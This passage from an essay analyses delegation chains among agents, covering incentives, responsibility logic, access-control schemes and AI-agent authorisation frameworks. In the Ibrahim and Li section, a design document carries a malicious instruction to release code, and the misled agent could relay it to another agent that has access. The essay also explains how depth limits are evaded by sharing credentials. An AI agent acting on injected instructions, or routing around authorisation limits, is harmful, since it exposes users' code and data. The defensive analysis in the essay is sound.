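Shared incentives can raise a chain's overall success rate while making it fail on the shipments that matter most. Suppose one shipment in ten contains phones valuable enough to tempt every delegate. Each agent does its part properly for 45% of those shipments and 95% of the rest, so each still averages 90%. All three succeed on 78% of shipments overall, which is better than 72.9%. But they succeed on only 9% of the phone shipments, where A has the most to lose.

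B can also raise the chance of success by repairing other agents' failures. In an example from Falcone and Castelfranchi, Mary organises a scientific meeting and delegates registration to Peter and sponsorship to Alice. Mary may coordinate their work and step in when one of them falls short. If B notices 80% of C's and D's failures in time, and can replace either with an agent that has a 0.9 chance of success, each of their stages succeeds 97.2% of the time and the whole chain about 85% of the time. If A hired C and D directly, it would have to make those repairs itself.

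A must also know what B's 0.9 measures. If it comes from complete shipments, it already includes the failures of B's subcontractors, so multiplying by their success rates would count those failures twice.

### Choosing a subcontractor for someone else

To choose C well, B needs the competence to judge C and the disposition to choose for A's benefit. Even if B can judge every candidate perfectly, it may choose the one that serves its own interests.

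Suppose A pays B 10 for a successful booking and nothing for a failure. A good subcontractor succeeds 95% of the time and charges B 8 per attempt, while a poor one succeeds 60% of the time and charges 3. B expects to earn 1.5 with the good subcontractor and 3 with the poor one, so the better B is at judging subcontractors, the more reliably it will pick the poor one.

B would prefer the good subcontractor if it had to pay A more than about 4.3 for each failure. An honest failure costs A 40, so B needs to bear only about 11% of that loss. A certificate of B's skill at booking wouldn't affect B's choice of subcontractor.

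### Who is responsible for the booking?

B has a reason to choose well if it must answer for C's failures. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, base their account of responsibility on a legal principle, *qui facit per alium facit per se*, or roughly "he who acts through another has acted himself". They write T for an agent's responsibility for an action and S for its responsibility for a state of affairs. One agent can be responsible for another's being responsible, so S can be applied to T:

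If B is responsible for C's responsibility for the booking, then C is responsible for the booking (`S_B T_C book → T_C book`), and so is B (`S_B T_C book → T_B book`).

S_A T_B book  →  T_A book     If A is responsible for B's responsibility
                              for the booking, A is responsible for it too.
```

When A orders B to book the shipment, B acquires a commitment to A. B can meet it by booking the shipment itself or by ordering C to book it. If C books it, C becomes responsible for the booking, and A and B remain responsible too.

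These rules describe actions that succeed, because in this logic an agent is responsible for a booking only if someone makes it. If C never books, the commitments created by the two orders remain unmet. A can hold B to B's commitment, and B can hold C to C's, but C has made no commitment to A.

B may also have to answer for harm that it didn't ask C to do. Norman and Reed consider a consultant who releases a psychiatric patient, who then murders his family. They would hold the consultant responsible for making the murder possible, which could be negligence depending on what the consultant could foresee. They reject a stronger rule that could make the consultant directly responsible for the murder. Similarly, if C stole A's goods, B might be at fault for giving C the opportunity, depending on what B knew about C.

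A may want B to do the work personally, perhaps because it chose B for its skill. Norman and Reed express this by adding a condition to the order:

```
T_B book  ∧  for every other agent z:  not S_B T_z book
```

B must be responsible for the booking but must not make any other agent responsible for it. This rules out delegating by any means, including a command, a request or an indirect remark. Another agent can still be responsible for the same booking for reasons unconnected with B. The condition is only an instruction, so it works only if B is disposed to follow it.

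### Controls on onward delegation

A system that checks each grant of authority can enforce some limits whatever B intends. For example, the scheme by Bandmann and colleagues can stop a contractor from reading the documents it manages. The scheme describes permitted chains of delegation by a pattern of groups, in which a star means that a step can occur any number of times or not at all.

In one of their examples, Sweden contributes a task force to a United Nations operation. Its commanders let the UN high command arrange access to Swedish surveillance information:

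```
UN high command  →  (high command staff)*  →  UN staff
```

The high command and its staff can pass the management of access among themselves, but the permission to read the information must ultimately go to someone on the UN's staff. Each issuer can tighten these restrictions but can't loosen them. For example, the high command might let its staff give access only to operational personnel from one country. A staff member could then let a particular group of those personnel read part of the information, with no right to pass that access on.

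A pattern can also include conditions. Another country might let UN staff give Swedish forces access to its supplies, but only once an alert is in force.

Whether such a pattern helps A judge C depends on how agents join the groups. If a group admits only agents that have passed a relevant examination, the pattern supports A's belief that every member is competent. If the members' owners have posted money that they lose after a betrayal, the pattern gives A some reason to expect good conduct. Bandmann and colleagues also suggest requiring every chain between two organisations to pass through designated liaison officers. A could then leave the choice of C to an officer whose judgement and loyalty it already trusts.

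*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes an authorisation framework for AI agents that can limit delegation by narrowing the scope of authority as it passes down the chain, or by setting a depth limit, K, on further delegation. If K is 0, the delegate can't delegate again, and if K is 1, it can do so once. The paper also describes joint approval, in which a delegation takes effect only if, for example, two of three named parties agree.

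In Ibrahim and Li's core model, an agent gets access to a resource only if a valid chain of delegations leads back to a person who has that access. The agent must also have an active session in the relevant part of the organisation. Ibrahim and Li prove that every access by an agent meets these requirements. They don't prove that each delegation is narrower than the one before, because they let the policy's designer define what counts as narrower. They only outline how to add depth limits and joint approval.

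The main example is a team of coding agents. Alice, a developer, delegates to an agent called Planner, which lets DocReader read a design document and Copilot change the code. The document contains a malicious instruction to release the code. DocReader may try to follow the instruction, but the system blocks the attempt because DocReader has no access to the code.

DocReader could still tell Planner that the task requires a release, and Planner could pass that request to Copilot, which may have the necessary access. A narrow scope limits what a misled agent can do itself, but other agents may still act on what it tells them.

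With joint approval, other agents also judge C. Suppose each of three approvers mistakenly accepts a bad agent 10% of the time, and two must agree. If their mistakes are independent, a bad agent gets through only 2.8% of the time. If all three rely on the same rating, it still gets through 10% of the time.

| Control | A's competence belief about C | A's disposition belief about C | Other effect |
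|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of groups | Helps if joining requires skill | Helps if members lose something by misbehaving | Keeps access from outsiders |
| Narrower scope | No help | No help | Limits the damage C can do |
| Depth limit | No help | No help | Reduces the number of agents A has to judge |
| Joint approval | Helps if the approvers have tested C | Helps if they know how C treats clients like A | Makes it harder for B to choose C alone |

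Depth limits are also easy to evade. Szabo, in *Delegation and Agreement Based Certification Policy*, agrees with Bill Frantz that a ban on delegation is hard to enforce. B could let C use B's credentials, or submit C's work under its own name. A service can more reliably enforce a limit that doesn't depend on who is acting, such as one use per credential.

Szabo therefore argues that whether trust passes along a chain depends on what A is trusting the agents to do. If the carrier accepts a credential only once, A needn't believe that C will refrain from using it twice. But if A needs C to keep a customer list private, no check by the carrier can replace the belief that C will do so.

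### Making trust part of the authorisation check

A relying party can also consider its own beliefs when it checks a chain. *Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes*, by Aucher, Barker and colleagues, develops a logic in which the chain must be valid and the relying party must trust every agent in it with the action in question.

Two carriers could therefore examine the same certificates and reach different decisions because one trusts C and the other doesn't. The logic doesn't assume that trust passes from one agent to another, but a relying party can adopt that as a policy. In one example, if a computer science department trusts its university, it also trusts every agent the university trusts. Aucher and colleagues leave a more general treatment of transitive trust to future work.

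They also let trust determine what happens when A withdraws B's permission. A may still trust B and withdraw the permission only because a contract has ended. The system then cancels any permission B gave C that no longer has a valid basis. If this leaves C without a valid chain and A trusts C, A grants C the permission directly.

If A stops trusting B, the system also removes the permission from agents further down the chain that A distrusts, unless they hold it through a chain that doesn't depend on A. A therefore doesn't have to choose between keeping everyone B appointed and removing them all. In the earlier example of a manager who sold permissions, the owner could keep the agents it trusted and remove the rest.

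The logic represents trust as a single belief, though the agents in a chain need different qualities. If C does the booking, B may only need to be good at choosing a delegate, but C must be able to book. Both need to act in good faith. If A stops trusting C after a failed shipment, the logic doesn't record whether C was incompetent or unwilling.

### A supervised agent that hires an outsider

Many chains combine hierarchical supervision with dealings between peers. Suppose A, the manufacturer, owns B1, as in the supervision example, and B1 hires C from another company. A can instruct B1, read its records and replace it, but has none of these powers over C. Christianson observes that parties who cooperate to build online systems have no "lowest common boss" to whom they can take a conflict.

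Supervision can still improve the choice of C. A can give B1 a list of approved subcontractors, check whether C pays B1 a commission, and require approval for each hire. These measures make it harder for B1 to choose for its own benefit, but they don't improve its judgement of freight agents, so A must either test that judgement or draw up the list itself.

Once C has the order, A's monitoring of B1 offers much less protection. Under supervision, B1 was worth 42.8 per job because A stopped 90% of its misuse. If C is as skilled as B1 and as likely to misuse an order, but A can't stop any of C's misuse, A loses an average of 24.2 on each order B1 passes to C, plus the cost of supervising B1.

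A can, however, control what B1 sends outside the company. Suppose A blocks messages containing customer details, so that C receives only the ports and the size and weight of the cargo. If this reduces the cost of misuse from 200 to 60, an order passed to C is worth 31.8 before subtracting the cost of supervision.

Owning B1 also removes one form of protection. When B was independent, A could require it to pay for C's failures, which gave B a reason to choose carefully. Any compensation from B1 would now come from the manufacturer that owns it. A therefore needs a commitment from C's owner, because on Norman and Reed's account the manufacturer remains responsible for the booking even though it can't command the agent that makes it.
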